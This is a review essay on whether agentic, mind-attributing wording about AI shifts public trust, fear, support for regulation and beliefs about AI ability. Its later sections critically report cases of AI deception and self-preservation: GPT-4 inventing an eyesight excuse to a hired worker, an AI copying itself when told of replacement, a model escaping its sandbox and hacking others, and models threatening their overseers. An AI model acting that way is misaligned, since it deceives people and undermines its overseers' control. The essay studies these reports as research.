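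One possible reason is that these studies measured different kinds of knowledge. Someone who understands investments can judge the recommendation itself and has less need to judge the adviser by its manner. Knowing how to use AI does not let someone check whether a medical chatbot's answers are right. The measures were also crude. Reani and colleagues asked people to rate their own financial knowledge, and these ratings may reflect confidence. The AI competence score included attitudes such as the belief that AI will improve one's life, and people who believe this would be expected to trust a chatbot more.

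### Trust in advice and fear of catastrophe

None of these studies measured whether human-like wording changes people's fear of losing control of AI. Reani and colleagues asked about one investment recommendation, Silva Luna and colleagues about relying on AI for scientific information, and Dorsch and Deroy about AI in cars.

Trust in a system's advice and fear of the technology could even rise together. Competence makes advice safer to follow, but it also makes a system more dangerous if its goals are bad. A reader who learns that a model "plans many steps ahead" might therefore trust its travel plans more and worry more about where the technology is heading. Reporting only one of these changes would hide the fact that the wording both reassured and alarmed the reader.

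Silva Luna and colleagues measured fear by asking how anxious, scared or startled people had felt while reading, which is different from fear of catastrophe. In the chatbot experiment, people who had read about AI's benefits felt less of this fear than people who had read about its risks, but the lower fear accounted for only about 0.05 points of extra trust in the chatbot on a seven-point scale. Participants also rated the statement that AI technologies are a threat to humanity, which is much closer to the public argument. They did so before reading anything, as part of their AI competence score, so their answers could help predict trust but could not show whether the descriptions had changed their minds.

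## From perceived risk to support for regulation

The last step of the popular claim is that seeing more danger in AI makes people want more rules for it. In surveys, people who worry more about AI do want more rules. But when researchers make people more worried, support for rules rises much less than worry does.

### What worried people want

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from the summer of 2023. The sample matched the census on age, education, income and several other characteristics. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements about risk: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm them personally, people in the USA, or future generations.

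They also rated six policy statements. Three were for or against slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation. The other three supported bans on developing "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", on data centres large enough to train such systems, and on developing sentience in robots or AIs.

Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI down and at 0.64 with support for bans. Among people with similar demographics and trust, a one standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans. Demographics and trust together explained 28% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 20% for bans. Adding perceived risk raised both figures to 46%.

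Trust also mattered, though less. In the same analysis, people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of a slowdown (−0.14) and about as supportive of bans as others. People who trusted governments more were somewhat more supportive of a slowdown (0.16) and bans (0.12).

On its own, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). The link turns positive only when the analysis compares people who trust AI companies and AI products equally. This is because people who trust governments also tend to trust companies and their products, which goes with wanting fewer restrictions. Two of the three questions in the measure also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so they partly measured belief in governments' competence. When Bullock and colleagues kept only the question about trust, both positive links shrank to 0.08.

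A larger and more recent survey found a similar link with risk but not with trust. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that "AI requires regulation". Trust in government, trust in technology firms and political ideology made no reliable difference. The results may differ because Bullock and colleagues mostly measured confidence that governments can regulate AI, and because agreeing that AI needs some regulation is a much weaker position than supporting a ban.

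### Why the surveys do not settle cause

Bullock and colleagues point out that they could not test cause and effect. They asked about risk and policy once, in the same survey, and several causal explanations would fit the same correlations.

Worry about AI may lead people to want regulation, as is often claimed, but their policy views may also come first. Someone who thinks building a sentient machine is wrong in principle will support a ban, and may then rate the dangers as high to fit that view. Or a general unease about new technology may produce both the worry and the support for regulation, in which case making people more worried about one danger would do little to change their policy views.

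Survey-answering habits can also add to the correlation. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they see, and agreeing with any of the four risk statements or three ban statements expressed concern about AI. Bullock and colleagues checked for such distortion and found that a single common factor accounted for 37% of the variation in the answers, below the 50% that researchers usually treat as a warning sign. They acknowledge that the check is only suggestive.

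In an experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of invented regulatory proposals with randomly chosen features and asked which they preferred. People chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often, and this preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky. The experiment randomized the proposals' features but not how risky people thought AI was, so the link between perceived risk and preferring safety is still a correlation.

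Testing the link properly means making a random half of the participants more worried and then asking both halves about policy.

### Raising worry with headlines and articles

Researchers have mostly changed how much people worry about AI by changing the content of what they read. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about the effect of verbs that imply AI has a mind, but they do show how much a change in worry affects support for regulation.

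Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest set of experiments, three in the US and UK during 2024 with 10,800 participants. They tested the common criticism that talk about extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. If so, a message could raise fear of one danger while weakening demand for rules against another. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none.

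Headlines about catastrophe raised the belief that AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, participants who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result after correction for multiple tests. In the third, which had more participants, they rated it 0.11 points higher. Whichever headlines they read, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

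Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for a petition on responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, about support for AI governance and policies. However, their article reports only participants' judgments of how capable AI is of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome is and how large its impact would be. It therefore shows that people can take on a new worry without dropping the old ones, but leaves open whether they then want more regulation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, concludes that nobody has yet established what part human-like descriptions play in making speculative dangers vivid.

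An American experiment from May 2024 did report policy views. The researchers gave 3,165 people a short definition of AI as the ability of computers to "learn and act like humans". The control group read only this definition, while the others also read one of two mock news articles of about 400 words. One described better health care, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other covered the same topics but stressed errors, surveillance, students who never learn to write, and harm by "unfeeling" robots. That last danger comes from a machine's lack of feelings, which shows how a text could frighten people by denying a machine a mind. Because every group read the definition, its human-like wording stayed constant.

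The article about risks lowered people's views of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and moved their judgement of whether benefits outweigh risks by 0.67 points towards risk. Their rating of how important it is "for the federal government to regulate the further development of artificial intelligence" rose by only 0.21 points (p = 0.008). The article about benefits made people more optimistic but did not reduce their support for regulation.

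The published averages and p-values allow a rough estimate of standardized effect sizes. A gap of 0.21 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 0.08 and, given the study's group sizes, a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The effect on support for regulation is then a d of about 0.12. If answers about risks and benefits varied as widely, the effect on those was a d of about 0.37, so the effect on support for regulation was about a third as large as the effect on perceived risk.

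These figures are best treated as approximate, for two reasons. The published text gives identical numbers for the balance of risks and benefits and for support for AI development, so one set may be a copying error. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. Nobody in the control group could fail that check, so the groups may differ a little.

### Electricity instead of extinction

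Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested a worry about AI's energy use, which is unrelated to whether AI has a mind. Of their 2,142 American participants, some read that AI in every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, others read that AI could cut energy use and emissions from buildings, and a control group read neither. Participants answered on scales from −100 to +100.

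The text about electricity use lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29.4 points. Agreement that "AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation" rose by 5.4 points, from 41.7 in the control group. That is less than a fifth of the change in belief, even though the policy question concerned the same harm people had just read about. The p-value of 0.027 comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.054. Assuming the five groups were roughly equal in size, the effect on agreement is a d of about 0.11, close to the effect of the mock news article.

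The text about energy savings improved people's view of AI's environmental effect by 20.5 points and lowered support for stricter regulation by 4.2 points, though the latter could be due to chance. The same text raised support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. People had just read about AI in buildings, which the subsidies would support. So beliefs can change policy views a good deal when the policy follows directly from the message.

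### Fear, hope and a federal agency

Campaigners often ask whether frightening people is a good way to win support for regulation. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction) reports an Oxford master's dissertation on this question. The study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles on AI catastrophe. One article emphasized the danger, one emphasized promising efforts to prevent it, and one moved from fear to hope.

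The fearful article raised perceived risk most, and the hopeful article raised it least. Among readers of the fearful article, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

The study measured support for regulation by asking whether people would support a federal AI agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the US. All three articles raised support compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, which summaries of the study often leave out. The study is therefore only weak evidence that a hopeful article raises support more than a fearful one.

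The hopeful article probably had a slight lead because its readers found it more credible and were more likely to think that regulation would work. Hopeful feelings do not explain the lead, since people who felt more afraid were more in favour of the agency. These links are again correlations, because people were randomly assigned an article but not their beliefs about regulation.

The articles ranked differently on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fearful article raised support most, and people who felt hopeful supported a pause less. A pause makes sense to people who think disaster is close, while those who think the danger is manageable have more reason to want an agency. Johanna, who tested many things without firm hypotheses, advises caution about all of these results. Each emotion also had only one article, so any other difference between the texts could be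 responsible.

### An AI that deceives, in four steps

The material closest to the dispute about wording comes from market research. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds of focus groups from July and August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they react to a message from moment to moment. The firm wanted to learn which arguments for AI safety rules persuade conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

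The most persuasive script began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children. It then described an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment), hacked others and used deception. Next it covered possible catastrophes, and it ended with a list of proposed rules.

The first-round script relied on warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and did not mention the incident. It convinced liberals fairly well and conservatives hardly at all. Once the script included the incident, participants stopped dismissing talk of catastrophe as scaremongering, and many were horrified by the story.

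This shows at most that a real event persuades people better than an executive's opinion. The new script changed the facts, and no group heard the same incident described in mechanistic terms. Focus groups are small, and without random assignment nobody can separate the effect of the new script from the effects of new participants or other changes the firm made at the same time, such as openly mentioning Hollywood. Participants then brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps partly because of that mention.

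The first round also showed that participants supported the six listed rules, such as a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This weakens the case for the whole sequence, because the fear that the deception story added was not needed for support.

### How much worry gets through

The experiments with Corion, an invented office assistant, suggest the same pattern. Describing its autonomy raised perceived harm but did not measurably raise support for bans, though the experiments could have missed a real effect on that support.

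Suppose that worry really causes support, and that the whole correlation r between them reflects this. People who are one standard deviation more worried are then r standard deviations more supportive. If a text raises worry by d, it raises support by

d × r

In the first Corion experiment, Pauketat and colleagues found an effect of 0.28 on perceived harm and a correlation of 0.51 between perceived harm and support for bans, so support for bans should rise by 0.28 × 0.51, or about 0.14. The table repeats this calculation for the three experiments that described Corion's autonomy. Its last column uses the 16/d² rule to estimate the sample size needed for a reliable test.

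| Experiment | Effect on harm (d) | Correlation, harm and bans | Expected effect on bans (d) | People per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 127 | 800 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 370 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 725 | 3,900 |

None of the experiments came near the required size. Even if the link were fully causal, the chance of a significant result would have been about 20% in the first experiment, 31% in the third and 23% in the fourth. The chance that none of the three would give a significant result would have been about 40%. The effect on bans in the first experiment was 0.12, close to the predicted 0.14.

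The link is probably weaker than this, though. The three results average near zero, with a margin of error of about 0.08, but if the link were fully causal, they should average about 0.09. The experiment with the mock news article is also evidence of a weaker link. The article's effect on support for regulation was about a third of its effect on perceived risk, while the correlations in the surveys are around 0.6. If the article affected views on regulation only by making people more worried, perhaps half of the correlation is causal. That estimate is rough because the surveys and the experiment asked different questions.

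If mind-attributing wording raised perceived risk by a d of 0.1, about the most one could reasonably expect from a single text, a third to six-tenths of that effect might carry over to support for regulation. Support would then rise by a d of 0.03 to 0.06. In a poll where 68% of people want more regulation, that would raise the figure to between 69% and 70%. An experiment would need about 18,000 readers of each version to detect the smaller effect reliably.

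### Why the rest gets lost

Arithmetic explains why effects shrink along the chain, but people also have reasons to separate their worries from their politics.

Many Americans already want regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July poll, found 89% support for compulsory disclosure of safety tests. Someone who already strongly agrees cannot agree more after reading a frightening article, so any increase in support has to come from the few who don't.

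This cannot explain the lack of an effect on bans, however, because average support for bans in the survey by Bullock and colleagues was 4.7 on a seven-point scale, which left ample room for an increase.

Others are worried but doubt that rules would help. Liberals in the second round of dial tests feared that companies would flout regulations or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but were more open to specific measures. Some conservative men objected that nothing would bind China, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement. More fear may make people like these more pessimistic without changing their minds about policy.

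Support for regulation also depends on how people judge the government's record, apart from how much risk they perceive. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of European survey data, found that awareness of AI did not translate directly into support for legal rules. Whether people thought existing regulation was adequate was among the strongest predictors. In the Annenberg survey of Americans, similar shares of Democrats (41%) and Republicans (36%) expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, but 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Part of that larger gap may reflect opinions of the president, a Republican.

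Survey questions also often ask about policies that don't match the fear. For its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of options. Of these voters, 66% chose mandatory safety standards over a ban on more powerful AI, but 63% chose the ban over no regulation. A worried person who prefers standards could therefore look indifferent to regulation in a survey that asks only about bans, as the Corion experiments did.

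People can also support regulation without treating it as a priority. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who are campaigners, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that years of warnings about extinction have not made the public demand action, even though most people agree with regulation when polled. In their test of messages on 1,063 people, those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. In their survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Their advice suits their aim of mobilising people, which is harder than getting them to agree with a survey question.

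Public opinion on a specific policy can also change while general worry about AI stays about the same. Between the Annenberg surveys of early spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. People can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills or water use without fearing the AI it runs.

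## Whether agentic risk talk inflates beliefs about what AI can do

Many critics of human terms for AI worry less about fear or regulation than that such terms make the technology look better than it is. Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, defines hype as misrepresenting and over-inflating what AI systems can do and how well they do it, and counts the use of human terms as part of it.

One of Placani's examples is a 2018 New York Times article about AlphaZero, a program that had beaten the reigning computer champion at chess. The article said AlphaZero played "intuitively and beautifully" and won by "thinking smarter, not faster". Readers who take this literally may expect the program to show good sense about things other than chess. Inie and colleagues describe this as a spillover, in which people who see that a system is good at finding patterns in data may assume it is also good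 at complex decisions or ethical judgements, though nobody has shown that it is.

The complaint dates back to at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott, quoted in Bender and Inie's Tech Policy Press essay, objected to researchers naming the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He wrote that they should call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something. In *Unhype Artificial ‘Intelligence’! A proposal to replace the deceiving terminology of AI*, Hunger (2023) suggests a similar test for headlines. In Hunger's view, nobody would ask whether statistics can be creative, so when a journalist asks whether artificial intelligence can be, the name prompts the question. Hunger would replace it with "automated pattern recognition", and "machine learning" with "machine conditioning".

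Warnings can also exaggerate what AI can do. Someone who warns that AI may scheme seems to be attacking the industry, but also credits its machines with being clever enough to scheme. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts the industry's picture of an all-powerful technology but replaces the promised benefits with dangers.

The full criticism of agentic risk talk has three parts: agentic wording leads people to think AI is more capable than it is, warnings about scheming AI work as advertising, and the resulting attention benefits AI companies. Experiments on readers can test whether wording changes beliefs about what AI can do. Testing whether warnings help sell products would require data on buyers or investors. Whether the companies benefit overall also depends on the rules and lawsuits that the same attention may bring.

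Placani's argument is partly about the meaning of "hype". If hype is exaggeration, describing a system as having human traits it lacks is hype even if no reader believes it, so experiments on readers could not refute this. But Placani also expects such descriptions to lead to mistaken beliefs and "overblown fears and hopes", which can happen only if readers take the wording seriously. Like Hunger, Placani supports this claim with examples rather than measurements.

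### How the CAPTCHA story grew

The essayist in Quanta Magazine traced one exaggeration, Harari's story about GPT-4 hiring a human to solve a CAPTCHA, from its source to television. The story comes from a test by the Alignment Research Center, a research group.

The researchers set the task, supplied the account, the credit card and the false name, and dealt with Taskrabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, on the model's behalf. When the model lost track halfway through, they reminded it that it could not solve CAPTCHAs but the person it had hired could. The model did come up with the excuse of poor eyesight itself. The essayist finds this only slightly scary, because the internet is full of accounts of how hard CAPTCHAs are for people who can't see well, which makes the excuse a statistically likely one.

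OpenAI then described the episode in GPT-4's system card, its report on how it tested the model, but left out the prompts and the help. Harari's version is nearly identical. He told it on two television programmes, where one host called it terrifying, and repeated it in a New York Times op-ed. In January 2026 he told politicians and executives at Davos that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive".

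The story became exaggerated mainly because people left out what the researchers did. Harari uses ordinary verbs such as "asked" and "told", and a mechanistic version with the same omissions would also mislead. For example, "The system output a request to hire a worker" still doesn't specify who wanted the worker hired. A writer could correct the story by adding what the researchers did, without changing any verbs. This can be hard to get right, and Quanta Magazine itself had to correct its account of how humans had guided the model.

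Geoffrey Hinton told a similar story in a London lecture in July 2025. He said researchers had told a chatbot they were going to replace it, and it had copied itself to another server. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". The essayist compared this with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. They then planted an email saying that the company was dropping that goal and explaining how the chatbot could copy itself. When the essayist asked Hinton about this, he said the remarks came from a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4.

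Hinton also defended the conclusion, arguing that any sufficiently intelligent system that can set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagrees, noting that someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop them. Their disagreement is about how intelligence works, so a more careful account of the test would not settle it.

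In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues raise the same worry about the science behind these stories. They compare studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and read human traits into the animals' behavior, and Summerfield and colleagues warn that people who study scheming risk doing the same.

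### Do human verbs make AI seem more able?

Inie and colleagues tested something close to this by asking participants which product would give its users better output. Participants split almost evenly between products described in human-like terms and products described plainly. Only one of the eight product pairs, the recommender systems, showed a statistically significant preference for the human-like description (p = 0.04). With eight pairs, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time.

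Human-like terms can even count against a product. One participant chose the plain version of a legal tool, reasoning that it didn't use neural networks and so was probably more accurate. Critics say biological metaphors such as "neural" make AI sound better than it is, but this participant associated the term with lower accuracy.

Hou and colleagues, who compared mind-attributing and mechanistic explainers, asked more directly about ability. Participants said whether AI would manage medical treatment at least as well as human doctors in 10 to 20 years, and answered a similar question about teachers. They also said whether they would prefer an AI in each role, and whether AI would replace human experts and human interaction.

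The only hint that wording matters came from the question about teachers. The share who expected AI to match teachers rose from 30% to 34% among readers of the mind-attributing LLM packet and fell by about one point among readers of the mechanistic packet. The gap of roughly five points has a p-value of 0.052, which implies a margin of error of about five points either way.

The Bayes factor is 1.60 in favour of an effect, which is inconclusive, and it stays between 1.18 and 2.08 when the alternative hypothesis assumes a wider or narrower range of effect sizes. The p-value is the smallest of the experiment's 26. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one that low about three times in four.

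The other answers about AI's ability don't strengthen the hint. Readers of the mind-attributing LLM packet again rated AI's ability about five points higher on the question about doctors than readers of the mechanistic one, but for recommendation systems the gap was about four points in the opposite direction. Both results were inconclusive. The LLM data favour no difference between the groups on whether AI will replace experts, by a factor of 4.35. Expectations that AI will match teachers fell by about one point in both groups that read about recommendation systems.

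By a rough calculation, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about seven percentage points or more on the teacher question, so it would usually have missed an effect on one reader in 20 or 30.

The verbs also had little chance to change beliefs about the model's ability, because both LLM versions of the packet covered the same OpenAI announcement, which reported that a new model performed about as well as PhD students on hard tests in physics, chemistry and biology. The reading quiz asked participants which kind of student the model's answers resembled. People who have just learned a system's test results may have no need to infer its ability from whether the writer says it "thinks". Human verbs might matter more in news coverage that gives no such results, as much of it doesn't.

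The name of the technology could matter more than the verbs used to describe it. Bender and Inie mention research in which people associated higher competence with "artificial intelligence" than with "decision support systems", "sophisticated statistical models" or even "machine learning". Hou and colleagues couldn't have detected this effect, because the mechanistic packet also describes an LLM as a type of AI. The research gives some support to Hunger's proposal to drop the term "artificial intelligence", though readers may rate it higher because they take it to mean a more advanced product.

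### What the catastrophe articles did to beliefs about ability

If warnings about AI lead people to overestimate what it can do, readers of the Doomsday packet should have seen AI as more capable after reading it. The packet includes a claim that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

The share of people who expected AI to replace human experts rose by about nine percentage points, but the Bayes factor was 2.60, which is inconclusive. The share who expected it to match teachers rose by about four points, the share who expected it to match doctors fell by about four, and the combined score for replacing human work hardly changed.

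Only 97 people read this packet, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The question about experts is also ambiguous. Someone may expect AI to replace experts because it will outperform them, or because employers will use it even though it is worse. Alarming articles could easily lead a reader to believe that employers will do this.

The same people changed their minds much more clearly about whether AI is good for society and whether testing can make it safe. They seem to have concluded that AI is more harmful without concluding that it is much more capable, which critics who call agentic risk talk hype would not expect.

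### Are warnings advertising?

The essayist in Quanta Magazine notes that companies publish system cards voluntarily, though the cards resemble the list of side effects in a drug commercial. The essayist asks why a company would make its product sound scarier than it is, and suggests that perhaps this publicity is better than any advertising it could buy, because the public is awed as well as afraid.

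The essayist gives no figures on sales, sign-ups or investment. To test the idea, researchers would have to show some people a warning and measure whether they then use or buy the product more, or compare what customers and investors do before and after a company publishes an alarming test. Placani and Hunger report no such evidence either, so the advertising claim is a guess about how audiences behave and what companies intend.

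Some research suggests that awe can make people want a product. Bender and Inie cite a 2025 article which found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, and more likely to see it as magical and feel awe when it does things that seem to need human qualities. The finding is a correlation, and the awe came from watching AI carry out tasks rather than from reading about its dangers.

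Experiments on ordinary readers mostly suggest the opposite. In the German study by Silva Luna and colleagues, readers of an article about a medical chatbot trusted the technology less when the article stressed risks than when it stressed progress, and the catastrophe articles lowered faith in safety testing. But these studies measured attitudes, and people can distrust a technology and buy it anyway. A firm that fears its competitors, or an investor looking for the most powerful technology, may interpret a frightening test result differently from the public.

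The kind of warning probably matters too. A report that a model can find security holes is useful to a company that sells security software, but customers have no obvious reason to pay for a defect, such as a model threatening its boss.

The Quanta essay contains a version of this objection. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that a machine with real autonomy would put its own existence before anyone else's goals. Nobody could send such a robot to Mars, because it would refuse the trip as too risky. The essayist concludes that a truly autonomous AI would be a much less useful product because it might refuse requests. If so, stories about AI with a will of its own can only sell AI to people who notice how powerful it seems and overlook that it might not do what they ask.

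A company may have motives other than advertising for publishing an embarrassing test. Its researchers may think the danger is real, it may expect the story to come out anyway, or it may want rules that its rivals would also have to follow. Any of these motives could lead to the same system card, so the card is poor evidence for any one of them. A warning written purely to attract attention could still describe a real danger.

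### Who gains from the attention

Hunger's history of the term "artificial intelligence" gives some support to the claim that attention brings in money. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy preferred it to the drier "automata studies" as the name for the field, and Hunger describes the new name as successful in generating funding. But Hunger also recounts how exaggeration later hurt the field, when researchers did not keep their generous promises and funding fell in the late 1970s, in what people now call the first AI winter.

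Drawing on a critique of human terms for AI by Inie, Zukerman and Bender in First Monday, Glessmer (2026), an academic who writes about teaching, now intends to say "AI products" rather than "AI tools", as a reminder that companies sell them for profit. "Tool" is a mechanistic word, so the suggestion is a useful warning that wording can avoid implying a mind and still make the seller look good.

Hunger also argues that hype hides the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested a similar claim about warnings of catastrophe and found that headlines about extinction did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. The attention may even hurt the companies. In Engagious's focus groups, a script about an AI model that escaped its test environment made people take calls for safety rules more seriously. Whether a company gains overall depends on whether the publicity helps it more than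 the rules would hurt it, and nobody has estimated either effect.

### Exaggeration depends on the date

Calling something hype implies a comparison between what people believe and what is true, so the charge has to be reassessed as the technology changes. The essayist was right that Harari overstated what GPT-4 had done, but that doesn't show that later systems can't do what Harari described.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Two months earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves unsolved since 1991. A journalist who wrote in 2023 that AI could do either of these things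 would have been exaggerating, but the same claim is now accurate.

Suppose a reader's belief about AI's ability is b, the wording of an article raises it by w, and the true level is c. The article leaves the reader with an exaggerated picture only if

b + w > c

Experiments on wording estimate w, but without b and c they can't show whether a rise in belief is an error or a correction. If many people already underrate AI, the same human verbs could make some readers' beliefs more accurate while leading others to overestimate it. For example, the question about teachers concerns what will happen 10 to 20 years from now, so nobody can check the answers until at least 2036.

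Some parts of the hype charge do not go out of date like this. Hunger says that machines do not learn, because learning requires consciousness and a self, and no test result can refute a claim based on that definition. Placani says more cautiously that it is a mistake to credit current AI with beliefs and desires, but that whether AI could develop human qualities such as awareness is an open question. Both claims are about what goes on inside the machine, while the UK institute's result is about what it accomplishes.

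### Overstated ability and overstated intention

A text overstates an AI system's ability when it describes the system doing something it could not have done under the stated conditions. It overstates intention when the system did act as described, but the text credits it with a wish, plan or motive that it lacked or that somebody gave it.

The AlphaZero article overstates the program's inner life, but the program's victories were real. Placani gives another example, a study in which health professionals compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to 195 patient questions. They rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, and fewer than 5% of the doctors'. Placani objects that empathy involves sharing another person's feelings, which a chatbot can't do. That may be correct, but the professionals still found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic.

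Harari's CAPTCHA story overstates both GPT-4's intentions and its abilities. It presents GPT-4 as having thought of hiring someone, when researchers had told it to, and implies that it could manage the hiring alone, when they had to help. If the essayist has identified the right test, Hinton's story about the copied chatbot mainly overstates intention, because the chatbot did make the copy but people had supplied the goal.

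Much of the writing about hype doesn't separate beliefs about how capable AI is from beliefs about whether people can control it. Brookings, for example, blames human terms for the misconceptions that AI has intelligence comparable to ours and that it is beyond human control. Someone could hold either belief without the other, since a system may outperform experts and still stop whenever its user tells it to, and a badly made one may be both stupid and hard to stop.

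Technical words such as "agent", "alignment" and "hallucination" make the confusion easy because they have both a narrow technical meaning and a broader human one, and people can use both at once. The philosophers Travis LaCroix and Fintan Mallory and the computer scientist Sasha Luccioni call this "strategic polysemy" in a 2026 paper that Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) quotes. To an engineer, an agent may be a program that carries out several steps with software tools, while other readers may think of someone with purposes of their own.

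A writer who has overstated an AI's ability should report the conditions, including how much people helped, whether safeguards were on and how often the system failed, while one who has overstated its intention should say who chose the goal. Correcting an overstated intention doesn't necessarily make a story reassuring. Mitchell thinks that AI's supposed instinct for self-preservation is an illusion, and that people overestimate what AI can do. But she also warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it were only playing a role.

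Experiments rarely separate the belief that an AI is highly capable from the belief that it has a will of its own. Colombatto and colleagues' intelligence score combined reasoning with deciding, and the agency dimension in Gray and colleagues' survey combined memory with self-control. A high rating on scales like these could reflect either belief, and only the second is the mistake that critics of scheming stories worry about.

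## Whether mechanistic wording makes people underrate danger

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and decide that a system is harmless because it has no mind. Someone who hears that a chatbot is "just a program" or "spicy autocomplete" may conclude that it cannot pursue an outcome, work around an obstacle or mislead anyone.

In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper argues that mechanistic wording can make people underrate AI's dangers. Piper was answering a 2025 Atlantic article by Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote that chatbots produce text by making "statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Piper argues that if that were the whole story, readers could dismiss warnings that AIs might act against human interests as easily as they could dismiss the industry's promises.

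Piper thinks it is false that the chatbots people use only predict text, because learning to predict internet text is just the first stage of their training. To show what that stage produces, Piper installed GPT-2, an old model with no further training, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with made-up history instead of answering. Later training teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers its makers approve of.

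One of Piper's readers objected that every language model is still a next-token predictor (a token is a word or part of a word), and that later training only shifts its predictions. Scott Alexander addressed this objection in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that prediction shaped these models but denies that we can infer from this how they work inside. He compares them to humans, whom evolution shaped to survive and reproduce but who don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic.

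Alexander's example comes from Anthropic researchers who studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally a next-token task. They found that the model tracks its position in the line along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates these curves to compare quantities. "It predicts the next token" correctly describes the task but leaves out how the model does it.

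*Against LLM Reductionism*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists beliefs that words like "autocomplete" encourage, including that language models rely purely on memorisation, have nothing sophisticated going on inside them, and cannot make or carry out plans. One piece of evidence against the first two comes from a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the moves the model predicted changed accordingly. The post argues that nobody knows enough to hold the listed beliefs with any certainty, though it does not claim that all of them are false.

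The newsletter Clearer Thinking compares people who dismiss AI as "merely" next-token prediction to those who called early warnings about Covid alarmist. The comparison illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it, because many predicted disasters never happened.

### The work done by "just"

These writers object to the word "just" more than to mechanistic verbs. "The chatbot runs a program" is true of every chatbot, and nobody would be reassured to hear that a missile's guidance system runs a program. "It's just a program" adds the claim that the program cannot do certain things. Because that claim is factual, a test of wording alone could not include it in only one version of a text.

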